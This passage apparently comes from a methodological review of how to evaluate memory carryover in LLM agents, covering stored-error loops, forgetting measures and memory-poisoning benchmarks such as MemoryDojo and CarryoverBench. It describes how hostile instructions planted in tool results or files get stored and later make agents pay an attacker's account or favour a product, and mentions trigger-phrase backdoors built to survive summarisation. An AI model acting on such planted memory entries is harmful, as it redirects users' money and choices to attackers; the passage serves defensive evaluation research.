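The gain of more than 60 points came from restoring the only evidence for an answer, and the questions were selected because that evidence had gone missing. It therefore doesn't measure the average effect of stored experience. The compactor is also a severe, hand-built rule. It merges two records when they share as little as 5.5% of their distinct words, and it reduced a user's four to seven records to fewer than two on average. Xu and colleagues designed it to isolate one kind of failure and did not evaluate it in a real product.

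More realistic systems showed much smaller effects. When the order changed, a simplified version of MemoChat, which summarises conversations by topic, wrote different text for all 63 questions, but accuracy moved by only 4 points, with an interval from −1 to 12. In A-MEM, which attaches tags and descriptions to its notes, changing the order altered the tags or descriptions every time, but the system put only the body of each note into the answering model's prompt. With so few records per user, though, neither system needed to discard much.

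The choice of questions raises a separate doubt. Xu and colleagues wanted only questions whose answers did not depend on the order of events, which rules out questions such as "what does the user prefer now?" Two readings by a language model agreed on 63 of 146 candidates. In a third reading under the same rules, the same model accepted only 25, compared with 70 and 77 in the first two, so the screen is unreliable. The main result doesn't depend on the screen. Among all 78 eligible questions for the compactor, whether or not they passed the screen, accuracy was 19% without the supporting record and 88% after it was restored.

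A correct answer does not show which record produced it, either. In 15 comparisons, both orders led to the same correct answer even though the two memories shared no supporting records.

### Stored errors that spread

RoutePrism's users had finished their conversations before the experiment began, but when an agent keeps working, its own answers become records that influence later answers. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop in three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networked devices. For each new task, the agent retrieves one to four earlier tasks with similar inputs and uses their solutions as examples.

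Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output stored with that task. They call this the experience-following property. The correlation alone is weak evidence that the stored output influenced the new one, because similar tasks often have similar correct solutions, so an agent with no memory would show some of the same pattern.

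In a second, more convincing comparison, Xiong and colleagues had AgentDriver retrieve the same examples but replaced its stored driving paths with correct ones. Performance differed immediately, and the gap widened over later tasks when the agent stored every result or a language model chose which to store. Because the retrieved tasks were the same, the errors in the stored solutions caused the worse performance.

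A simple calculation shows how such a loop can settle at a poor level. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time when it retrieves a correct solution and 20% of the time when it retrieves a wrong one (invented rates). If it starts with a few correct solutions and stores everything, the correct share $q$ of its memory moves towards the value at which new records are correct as often as old ones:

$$q = 0.7q + 0.2(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 0.4.$$

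The success rate falls from 70% to 40% although every task is equally hard. If the agent stored only correct solutions, the rate would stay at 70%.

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records. The strict rule stored a solution only if it matched the known answer closely enough, to simulate a careful human reviewer. The number of records at the end is in brackets:

| Rule for adding | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
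|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the initial correct records | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Add what passes the strict check | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing, and the third did about the same. The strict rule did best throughout, but it had access to the correct answers, which an agent in use would rarely have, so its advantage is an upper estimate of what filtering could achieve in practice. The figures also have no uncertainty intervals, and tasks that share a memory are not independent.

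They then tested ways of deleting records. One rule removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved in the recent past. Another removed records with a poor history, meaning that the agent had retrieved them several times and usually done badly on those tasks. These are the results with the strict check:

| Rule for deleting | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
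| Rarely retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor history | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both rules together | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting rarely retrieved records removed 60–83% of the memory with little loss of performance, so most records were evidently redundant. Deleting records with a poor history improved all three agents, but this method depends on good judgements of success. When a language model made those judgements, the same rule cut the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model sometimes rejected useful records.

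Deletion helped even though every added record had already passed the strict check. Some records closely resembled a new task but led to a different kind of solution, which Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. In the published version, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress that even seemingly correct solutions can mislead, and propose using the results of later tasks as free labels for the quality of stored records. These labels are confounded because EHRAgent retrieves four records at a time and the tasks vary in difficulty. A harmless record that it usually retrieves for difficult questions will be linked to poor results. Running copies of the agent with and without the record would measure that record's own effect.

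### The memory system or its contents

When an agent improves after using memory, the improvement may come from the stored experiences or from the method of storing and retrieving them. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* calls these the content and the architecture, and varies each independently as agents move from programming problems to mathematics. With all four combinations, an evaluator can measure the effect of the content within one architecture and the effect of the architecture with the same content. Comparing only an agent that has both with an agent that has neither would not separate these effects.

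The study covered five memory systems and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, under seven transplant conditions. Moving a memory architecture from programming to mathematics helped with some systems but not others. Moving the stored programming experience gave little benefit over having no memory when the agent could read the old records but not add new ones.

The largest gain was 15 percentage points for the weaker model and 7 for the stronger. Each is the best result among many conditions, so repeating those conditions would probably show smaller gains. In RoutePrism, by contrast, the weakest model benefited least from a restored record. The difference may be because a weak model has more to gain from worked examples but is worse at finding a particular fact in a long prompt.

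*Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* applies the same kind of design to the parts of a memory system, switching adaptation on and off separately for retrieval, writing and management during a similar change of subject.

### Forgetting behind a rising average

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, argue that an average score conceals what happens to an agent's memory over a long series of tasks. Their framework, SeqMem-Eval, therefore also tests the memory on unseen tasks and goes back to old ones. They ran memory methods on six series of tasks, including programming, mathematics and household simulations. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

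| Method | APIBench, during the series | APIBench, unseen tasks | MATH500, during the series | MATH500, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.5% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 67.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 73.9% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| G-Memory | 80.8% | 67.5% | 73.6% | 68.6% |
| ExpeL, one attempt per task | 70.6% | 66.7% | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| ExpeL, up to three attempts | 82.0% | 73.3% | 80.2% | 67.5% |

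APIBench tests whether a model can choose and call the right software tool, and MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems. G-Memory gained 16 points during the APIBench series, and the version of ExpeL with several attempts gained nearly 12 during the mathematics series, but neither gained anything on unseen tasks of the same kind. Part of ExpeL's gain came from the extra attempts, as the version with a single attempt gained only 5 points. Agents with memory built on the mathematics problems consistently scored lower on physics questions than the model without memory.

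For old tasks, SeqMem-Eval uses two measures. Let $a_i(k)$ be 1 if the agent solves task $i$ using its memory as it stands $k$ updates after first meeting the task, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{backward transfer}(k) = \text{average of } \big[a_i(k)-a_i(0)\big],$$

$$\text{forgetting}(k) = \text{average of } \Big[\max_{j\le k} a_i(j)-a_i(k)\Big].$$

Backward transfer measures whether later experience helps with earlier tasks. Forgetting is the number of tasks that the agent could once solve but no longer can.

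Backward transfer was often positive after a few updates, then fluctuated or shrank. With $k=1$, the agent was retested on a task right after its memory was updated with that task and feedback on its answer, yet its score often improved by less than 5 points and sometimes fell. Methods that kept only the most recent tasks could do worse on an old task once it had dropped out of the memory. Comparing the same task at two times removes differences in difficulty, so these results are good evidence of a weakness.

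The forgetting results are harder to interpret. Forgetting generally rose with the number of updates, but chance alone would produce this. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whatever its memory contains, its best result so far will exceed its latest by an average of 25 points after two tests and 47 points after five, although it has forgotten nothing. Qwen3-8B ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of its answers will have varied by chance. Measuring "forgetting" with a frozen memory would show how much to subtract for this.

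Dong and colleagues also report how far each method's running average fell from its peak. In the household simulation, Agent Workflow Memory's average fell from 100% to 51%. A running average can easily reach 100% over a few early tasks, and the later tasks may have been harder. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that all methods attempted the tasks in one fixed order, so the drop could come from the order, the memory or both.

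### Long histories and cooperation

More memory can also change how agents treat one another. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play four games in which each player can gain by letting the others down, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The games lasted up to 500 rounds, and players could see between 0 and 80 of the previous rounds. The researchers tested seven models, with three runs per setting.

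Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds of history and 21% of the time with 80 rounds. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. Without any history, however, most models rarely cooperated in the public goods and trust games.

The history was in the prompt during one long game, so these effects came from text still in the context window and are not carryover in the strict sense. They are relevant to the last step of carryover, in which an agent acts on what it has retrieved from memory. An assistant that loads a long log of disputes with a supplier at the start of every session would be in a similar position.

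To check that the content of the history mattered rather than its length, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike RoutePrism's replacement, however, the invented records were not neutral and may themselves have encouraged cooperation. The experiment therefore does not establish that the real records of betrayal had suppressed it. A third arm with 78 rounds of irrelevant text would help to separate these explanations.

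Further evidence comes from mixed games, which paired a player that could see 80 rounds with one that could see two. The player that could see more rounds cooperated less, by 28 points in the case of Llama-4-Scout. Both players had the same past, so the difference came from how much of it they could see. Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the game where it made the most difference, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% when it reasoned first, with 80 rounds visible in both cases.

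Longer histories also sometimes made runs vary more. For Llama-4-Scout in the public goods game, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points with two rounds visible and 24 points with 80. An early betrayal remains visible for longer and can affect how the whole game goes. When runs differ this much, three are too few to estimate an average well. An evaluator who plans a study of long memory from a pilot with short memory would choose too small a sample.

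### Testing for wanted and unwanted carryover

Any of these effects can help or harm. Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory makes the difference*, grouped the memories that conversational agents retrieved according to the role each one played. Memories that clarified a request made answers more accurate and more attentive to the user's constraints, while irrelevant ones led answers off topic. The same record can clarify one request and be irrelevant to another. An evaluator therefore has to classify each record together with the task, and decide what the agent should do in each case before seeing what it does.

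Suppose a purchasing manager tells the office assistant that the firm has a furniture contract with the supplier until the end of June. Control runs receive an equally long message about something unrelated. The evaluator then writes four later tasks and the correct behaviour for each (all rates invented):

| Later task | Correct behaviour | Correct with the record | Correct without it | Difference |
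|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order chairs for the firm in May | Use the contract | 90% | 40% | +50 |
| Order chairs for the firm in August | Compare suppliers | 55% | 80% | −25 |
| Advise a client on chairs | Compare suppliers | 60% | 80% | −20 |
| Book a caterer | Ignore the contract | 85% | 85% | 0 |

The record should affect only the first task, so the +50 is useful carryover and the −25 and −20 are harmful. If the evaluator recorded only how often the assistant recommended the supplier, the first three tasks would all show an increase, and the evaluator couldn't tell which increases were useful.

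Averaging the results across tasks would be just as misleading. The average change in accuracy is about 1 point, which looks like no effect. If 70% of the test tasks resembled the first and 10% resembled each of the others, the average would be a gain of about 30 points. Both averages depend on the evaluator's choice of tasks, so neither describes the assistant itself. The evaluator should therefore report each kind of task separately, as PersistBench does.

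Tasks where the record should not matter also help to identify causes. If the assistant became better at booking caterers after hearing about a furniture contract, the contract's content could hardly be the reason. The evaluator would look for another difference between the groups, such as the number of attempts or the amount of text in the prompt. Some of these tasks must closely resemble the relevant ones, as the August order does, because an assistant that ignores the contract when booking a caterer may still apply it after it has expired.

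Evaluators should specify the correct behaviour beforehand, because a plausible justification for the agent's answer is easy to find afterwards. For example, an evaluator who sees the assistant recommend the supplier to a client could decide that the firm's experience with that supplier was relevant. The people who label the tasks should therefore not see the agent's answers, though they will still disagree about some tasks. In RoutePrism, two readings of which records directly supported an answer matched on 125 of 146 questions, even though the readers could see the correct answer. Whether a past preference should influence a new request is harder to judge, so the evaluator should have at least two people label each task and report the results with and without the disputed tasks.

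## Benchmarks that follow a poisoned record through later sessions

The records in those studies came from ordinary work, but in memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that the agent acts on it later. The attacker usually can't write to the memory directly, so they plant the content in an email, web page or document that the agent will read during a normal task. *Hidden in Memory* studies attacks in which the false memory lies dormant and then resurfaces in several later conversations.

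Poisoning is convenient for measuring carryover because the outcome is easy to recognise. An assistant might recommend a furniture supplier for many reasons, but if it pays an account that appears only in the attacker's text, that text is almost certainly the cause. Two benchmarks from 2026, MemoryDojo and CarryoverBench, use outcomes like this to follow one planted input through later sessions, and their results seem to conflict on whether the input's effect fades.

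### Written, retrieved, acted on

For these benchmarks, the steps described earlier reduce to three: the agent or its software writes the planted input to lasting storage, a later session retrieves it (which here includes loading a file automatically), and the agent acts on it. If there is no other route, the overall success rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved}),$$

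where the bar means "given that". Each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous step, so the equation holds even if the steps are not independent.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured all three rates with XSPI-Bench, which gives an agent a memory, a file workspace and tools for shopping, travel or finance. In the shopping tasks, GLM-5.1 stored 37.0% of the planted inputs, later sessions retrieved 93.3% of those, and the model acted on all the retrieved inputs. It therefore acted on about 35% of all planted inputs (0.370 × 0.933 × 1.000). For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 28% (0.963 × 0.744 × 0.396).

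The two results look similar, but the models stop most attacks at different steps. Out of 1,000 attacks, GLM-5.1 would stop 630 at the writing step, while Llama would stop only 37 there and about 430 at the last step. Averages across models hide such differences. Multiplying the average rates for each step also doesn't give the exact average overall rate. Across all models and domains, the step averages were 77.4%, 86.3% and 64.6%, whose product is 43.1%, while the average overall rate was 41.9%.

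Conditional rates, such as the share of retrieved records that an agent acts on, can mislead when earlier steps filter the cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle, and that an agent acts on 20% of the crude records it retrieves and 80% of the subtle ones. If it stores and retrieves every record, it acts on 50% of them. If a filter blocks every crude record, the agent acts on 80% of the records it retrieves, although it treats each record as before. The share of all attacks it acts on falls to 40%. A higher rate at this last step is therefore weak evidence that one model is more likely than another to act on the same record, because the two models may have stored different attacks.

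The product covers only exposed runs, so it still includes the control rate. That rate is practically zero for a payment to the attacker's account, but not for choices an agent might make anyway. In XSPI-Bench, attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 74% of the time, attacks on the agent's actions 36%, and attacks on its preferences between options 7%. The supplier example belongs to the last group, where a low success rate could easily be the control rate.

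### MemoryDojo

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo from 155 sequences of tasks. Of these, 93 stay within one domain (office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack) and last 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four domains and last 5 to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences, but the agent starts with a memory of earlier conversations.

In each run, the researchers add one hostile instruction to one tool result, normally in the first session, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks. The instruction is meant to make the agent take a specific action, such as sending $10 to a given account or recommending a given hotel. After the first session, a judge model checks whether any of the instruction was saved to memory, even as a fragment or paraphrase. In every later session, the benchmark records whether the agent retrieved that content and whether it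 carried out the instruction.

With GPT-5.6-Luna and sequences from a single domain, four of the five memory systems stored the content in 98–99% of runs. Mem0, which extracts facts from each session, stored it in 61%. The systems differed much more in retrieval. A-MEM, which keeps linked notes on whole sessions, returned the content in 90% of later sessions, and Memora, which links facts to the conversations they came from, returned it in 86%. Letta, which keeps a core of memory permanently in the context window and searches the rest, returned it in 65%, and Mem0 in 57%. Graphiti had the lowest rate, at 33%. It stores whole sessions but returns only short statements of how things are related.

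Once the content was in the context window, the agent acted on it 23–24% of the time with four of the systems and 14% with Mem0. The attack succeeded in 21% of later sessions with A-MEM, 20% with Memora, 15% with Letta and 8% with each of the other two. Among the four systems other than Mem0, nearly all of the difference in success came from how often they retrieved the content.

This pattern depended on the wording of the attack. When a language model searched for more effective wordings, the attack's success rate with Letta rose from 15% to 46% of later sessions, which moved Letta from third place to first. Retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, but the agent acted on 64% of retrieved content instead of 24%. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the reworded content in every later session, yet the attack succeeded in only 15%. A success rate in such a benchmark therefore depends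 on the combination of memory system, model and attack.

Successes also cluster within runs. The published percentages for the original wording are consistent with 186 runs per system, two for each of the 93 sequences. With Letta, the attack succeeded in 217 later sessions across only 31 runs, or seven sessions per affected run. With A-MEM, it succeeded in 298 later sessions across 85 runs, or 3.5 per affected run. Runs averaged fewer than eight later sessions, so with Letta the attack tended to succeed in most of a run's later sessions or in none.

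Yang and colleagues also separate the entries written in the first session from later ones that repeat the content. An agent that obeys the instruction may record having done so, and the new record can then mislead it again. With A-MEM and the original wording, the agent retrieved at least one of these later entries in 40% of the sessions where it retrieved hostile content. In 8%, later entries were the only hostile content it retrieved, so deleting the original entry would not have protected those sessions.

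### The effect of lag and of a fuller memory

In the mixed sequences, Yang and colleagues group later sessions by their lag after the exposure, from the first ten sessions to lag 31 and beyond. The success rate fell with lag for A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora. For Letta it stayed at around 15% throughout, with retrieval above 50%.

All 31 sequences contribute to the first group, but only six are long enough to reach lag 31. The last group therefore differs from the first in its tasks as well as its lag, which could produce a decline without any forgetting. However, Letta went through the same sequences and showed no decline, so harder tasks alone probably don't explain the decline in the other four. Following only the six long sequences would show the effect of lag more clearly, though six is a small number of independent sequences, even with four attacks run on each.

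The topic of the later task mattered too. With Letta, the attack succeeded in 38% of sessions in its own domain but only 6% of other sessions, even though the poisoned record was retrieved almost as often (58% and 55%). Outside the attack's domain, the agent had less occasion to use the record.

The sequences with earlier conversations test something different from lag. Before the exposure, the researchers fill the memory with an average of 48 recorded conversations, so the hostile record has to compete from the start. These are the shares of later sessions in which the agent retrieved the content and in which the attack succeeded:

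| Memory system | Retrieved, empty memory | Retrieved, filled memory | Succeeded, empty memory | Succeeded, filled memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The comparison is a good one because both conditions use the same task sequences. The systems stored the content about as often as before, so the drop in attack success came after storage. Attacks on Letta went from the highest success rate to zero, perhaps because existing memories affect what the system promotes to its permanently loaded core, as Yang and colleagues suggest. The zero comes from 124 runs, but these are four attacks on each of 31 sequences. If each sequence counts once, the true share of affected runs could still be about 9%.

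A second comparison was between exposure at the start of a single-domain sequence and exposure halfway through it. With the later exposure, the success rate of the reworded attacks fell from 46% to 7% of later sessions with Letta, fell much less with A-MEM and Memora, and rose slightly with Mem0. This evidence is weaker because the later tasks differed between the two conditions. Both comparisons support the earlier warning that an experiment on fresh agents may overstate the influence of a new record on an agent that has worked for a year.

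### Whether the surroundings are a second channel

MemoryDojo also preserves the agent's surroundings, such as a simulated mailbox or bank account, between sessions. The hostile instruction does not remain there, because the researchers add it to the tool's reply rather than to the underlying email or file. But if the agent sends $10 to the attacker in session 1, it will see the attacker's account when it lists recent payments in a later session.

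The published rates allow a partial check. For every memory system, the retrieval rate multiplied by the success rate given retrieval equals the overall success rate. For example, with Graphiti and the original wording, 0.334 × 0.232 is about 0.078. All the successes must therefore have come from sessions that retrieved hostile content. About 940 of Graphiti's 1,418 later sessions retrieved no hostile content, and the attack never succeeded in those sessions, even though the agent had already carried it out in the first session of 23% of runs.

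This is fairly good evidence that changed surroundings alone were rarely enough, provided the researchers counted successes in the individual sessions where the record was retrieved, rather than calculating the rate by division. It also suggests that the baseline was near zero, even for the hotel recommendation.

However, the surroundings could strengthen the effect of memory. If an agent finds a note about payments to an account and then sees an earlier payment to it, the agent may be more willing to pay again. It may also read about the payment in the bank records and write a new memory, which MemoryDojo would count as spread through memory.

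Resetting the memory, the surroundings or both in copies of each agent, as described earlier, would show how each affects the attack's success. In an invented example, the attack succeeds in 20% of sessions when both are kept, 15% when only the memory is kept, and none when the memory is reset. Keeping the surroundings therefore adds 5 percentage points when the memory is also kept, but has no effect otherwise.

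### CarryoverBench

In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu and colleagues present CarryoverBench, a set of 101 attacks on a personal assistant in 12 settings such as banking and email. Thirty-five cover only the session in which the agent reads the hostile text, so they measure a direct effect. Another 30 are designed to add an entry to the task file, so that the agent carries out that entry when the heartbeat timer later prompts it. The last 36 target a memory file that the software loads into every session.

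The researchers first check whether the agent stored the entry. They then run five later rounds, each with a fresh agent in the same workspace. In the scheduled cases, the agent receives only the timer's standing prompt. In the memory cases, a user makes a natural follow-up request that never mentions the memory file. The researchers use fixed rules to judge whether the attack succeeded, for example by checking the recipient of a message.

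Converted from percentages to numbers of cases, the results for the five models were:

| Model | Scheduled: stored (of 30) | Scheduled: succeeded in rounds 1–5 | Memory: stored (of 36) | Memory: succeeded in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 8 | 6, 8, 6, 8, 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17, 16, 15, 15, 15 | 17 | 11, 11, 11, 12, 13 |
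| GLM-5 | 12 | 11, 11, 11, 11, 10 | 9 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23, 23, 23, 23, 21 | 24 | 16, 17, 17, 14, 15 |
| All five | 62 | 55, 54, 53, 52, 50 | 61 | 40, 43, 41, 41, 41 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not measurably decay over five rounds. The number of successful attacks stays flat in the memory cases and falls from 55 to 50 in the scheduled cases. Even if five scheduled cases stopped succeeding and none started, a change that one-sided would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

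### Why five flat rounds are not a washout result

A washout test needs something between exposure and probe that might remove the input's influence, and CarryoverBench has nothing like that. The agent does no other work between rounds, no background process summarises the file, and no newer notes compete with the hostile entry. Xu and colleagues describe each round as "an effectively identical input". The five rounds are therefore closer to five repeated probes at lag 1 than to probes at lags 1 to 5, and they mainly measure how much the answers vary when the stored record stays the same.

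The rounds were not quite identical, because the agent's actions left files behind. This affected the results when the researchers repeated the memory cases on Hermes, a different agent program. Qwen stored the hostile entry in 12 cases there, and the attack succeeded in 8 of them in round 1 but only 4 in round 5. The entry was still intact, but the agent had found its earlier replies and sent messages and concluded that the work was already done. A researcher who looked only at behaviour might have mistaken this for forgetting. Putting each probe to a temporary copy, as described earlier, would have kept one round from affecting the next.

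In at least one case, the user asked the assistant in the later session to check a folder of drafts again, and the planted document with the hostile text was still in it. The attack could have succeeded in such a session because the assistant read the text a second time, which would be a direct effect instead of carryover.

A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues avoids both problems. For two of the models, they let the agent store the entry, replaced the planted files with clean ones, and made four copies of the workspace. Each copy then received a different request:

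| Request to the copy | Qwen3-235B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The original request again | 16 of 28 | 4 of 6 |
| The same request reworded | 15 of 28 | 5 of 6 |
| A different request in the same domain | 0 of 28 | 0 of 6 |
| An unrelated request | 0 of 28 | 0 of 6 |

The first two rows are good evidence of carryover, because the hostile text could reach these sessions only through what the agent had stored. The last two rows show how much a flat curve depends on the request used as the probe. The memory file was in the context window in every copy, yet the attack never succeeded when the user wanted something else. The true rate for Qwen in those rows could still be as high as 10%. Xu and colleagues caution that the requests differed in topic and in whether they gave the agent a chance to carry out the attack.

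The agent program's prompts probably raised the success rates as well. The program loads the memory file with an instruction to apply saved preferences as standing instructions, without confirmation, and its timer prompts the agent to carry out each scheduled task without asking. An agent that obeys a hostile entry under these prompts is following its developer's instructions. The rates might be lower in a program that presented the same file as background information, although labelling the file as untrusted rarely changed what the tested models did once they had stored an entry.

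### How few cases lie behind the conditional rates

Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 nearly always acted on an entry once it had stored one. But it stored only one of the 30 scheduled entries and three of the 36 memory entries. The attack succeeded in all three memory cases, which gives a conditional rate of 100%. If the true rate is $p$, three successes in three attempts have probability $p^3$, and the lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value at which this equals 2.5%:

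$$p = 0.025^{1/3} \approx 0.29.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a model that acts on fewer than a third of such entries. The single scheduled case has a lower limit of 2.5%, so it barely constrains the conditional rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on each of its eight stored memory entries at least once, which gives a lower limit of 63%.

Counting a case as a success if the attack works in any of five rounds also raises the success rate. For Qwen's 24 memory cases, the attack succeeded in 14 to 17 in each round, but in 19 at least once. This way of counting is suitable for estimating whether harm ever occurs, but not how likely it is in the next session.

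The same shortage affects conclusions about defences. Adding a set of safety principles to the system prompt cut the number of scheduled entries that GLM-5 stored from 12 to 1. Its conditional success rate remained 100%, but was now based on one case. Xu and colleagues conclude that the defences they tested work mainly by preventing storage. The results support the claim about storage, but the better-defended models stored too few entries to show whether the defences also affect the later step.

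### Records that always load and records that must win a search

The difference between the two benchmarks is mostly due to retrieval. In CarryoverBench, the agent program loads the memory file every time, or a timer prompts the agent to open its task file, so the hostile entry doesn't have to compete with anything. In four of MemoryDojo's systems, the entry has to rank highly in a search, and each new session adds competing entries. Letta, the system whose results stayed flat, loads its core memory automatically.

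Xie and colleagues provide direct evidence for this explanation. In XSPI-Bench, later sessions retrieved all of the inputs stored in channels that load automatically, but only about half of those in channels that depend on a search. Most of the failures (79%) happened because the agent never searched. The evidence from Letta is weaker because Letta also searches an archive, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the same record in the core and in the archive.

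Automatic loading guarantees persistence only while the record stays in the part of memory that is loaded. When Letta's memory was filled, the hostile content rarely reached it in later sessions, and the attack never succeeded. A long-lived agent may therefore be fairly resistant to a new poisoned record that must first be selected for its core memory, but much less resistant to one that is already stored there.

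A test of files that load automatically also needs ordinary work between the exposure and the probe. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a small study of this kind with Claude Code, which keeps its memory in files and loads their index into each session. They exposed each agent to a hostile rule once, saved snapshots after zero, two and four unrelated sessions, and gave every snapshot the same task. Of 120 cases with GPT-5, the rule was still in memory in 60, 56 and 52 at the three snapshots, and the agent made the attacker's choice in 42, 39 and 36.

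The loss from memory is probably real. Eight rules disappeared between the first snapshot and the last and none appeared, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. At that pace, half the rules would be gone after about 19 sessions, although four sessions are too few to establish a pace. The change in behaviour is less certain. Nine cases stopped following the attacker and three started, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

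So neither a flat curve nor a falling one is typical of poisoned memory in general. An evaluator testing the office assistant should first find out which kind of channel a note about the supplier would enter, and whether anything there rewrites it.

### Clean arms, order, repeats and the unit of analysis

By the standards set out earlier, all four benchmarks have gaps:

| Benchmark | Matched clean arm | Order of later sessions | Repeated runs | Uncertainty |
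|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryDojo | For ordinary task performance and recall only | Fixed within each sequence | None described | No intervals |
| CarryoverBench | For ordinary task performance only | Same kind of probe every round | One storing session per case, then five rounds | Resamples whole attack tasks |
| XSPI-Bench | None described | One later session | Three | Standard deviation across repeats |
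| MemHarmBench | In a test with images only | One later session in the main study | Three in the main study, one in the others | Treats every run as independent |

The lack of a clean arm matters least where the attacker's goal is a specific payment or address, as it usually is in MemoryDojo and CarryoverBench. It matters more where the goal is to influence a choice. In the image test, Wang and colleagues showed agents a seller's picture with or without a hostile instruction. The agent later put the attacker's product first in 96 of 240 cases with the instruction and 6 of 240 without it, so the carryover was 37.5 percentage points. In 114 of the cases with the instruction, the researchers found no hostile rule in memory, but the agent still put the attacker's product first in 6 of them. At the clean rate, we would expect about 3, so ordinary error could explain roughly half. The rest may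 be due to chance, a rule that the check missed, or another channel.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) paired every case with a clean run. With GPT-4o, 95% of clean runs gave the correct answer, so at most 5% could have given the attacker's answer. With the hostile content in memory, 55% of runs gave the attacker's answer. The difference of at least 50 points is much more informative than the 55% alone.

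None of the four benchmarks tests how the order of ordinary sessions changes the result. In *MemForm* (2026), a DeepSeek model kept its correct behaviour on 77.5% of test queries when experiences reached its memory in random orders, but on 42.1% when the same experiences arrived in an order an attacker chose to mislead it. The attacker's order is an extreme case, but the result shows that order alone can change how an agent with memory behaves. MemoryDojo could test this by running each sequence in several random orders, subject to its rule that every task must remain feasible.

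CarryoverBench unintentionally shows why repeats are necessary. Xu and colleagues reran the storing session for the 36 memory cases before making the four copies. Although both models ran at temperature zero, Qwen stored 28 entries instead of 24, and GLM-5 stored 6 instead of 9. Conditional rates based on a single storing session per case don't reflect this variation.

However, repeated runs of the same case are not independent. In MemHarmBench, OpenClaw with GPT-5 made the attacker's choice in 360 of the 480 runs (75%) in which it had stored a hostile rule from outside content. Treating these runs as independent gives an interval of 71–79%, but they are three repetitions of about 160 cases. If all repetitions of a case always had the same outcome, the interval would be 68–82%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals ignore this dependence.

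CarryoverBench handles its five rounds correctly by resampling whole attack tasks, though tasks in the same setting share tools and are probably similar. Analysis by run would improve MemoryDojo most, because its main rates pool hundreds of later sessions and its successes cluster strongly. All five memory systems went through the same 93 single-domain sequences, so an analyst could calculate each system's rate on each sequence and compare the systems sequence by sequence.

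## Other memory-poisoning studies and the controls they used

Early research on memory poisoning assumed that attackers had more access than most real attackers would. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker could put records directly into the agent's memory. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary queries. But *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that those queries must still enter a memory that the victim later uses, such as one that several users share. Many later attacks use text that the agent reads during its normal work, as MemoryDojo and CarryoverBench do.

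MemoryGraft (2025) plants records of apparently successful past work, which the agent then imitates on similar tasks. This exploits the tendency to imitate that Xiong and colleagues found with ordinary memories. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called MemPoison, which is unrelated to Gao and colleagues' study of the same name. The planted record stays inactive until a later request contains a particular phrase, and it is built to survive the summarising and rewriting that many memory systems do before storing anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues report success rates of up to 95%.

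### What counts as success

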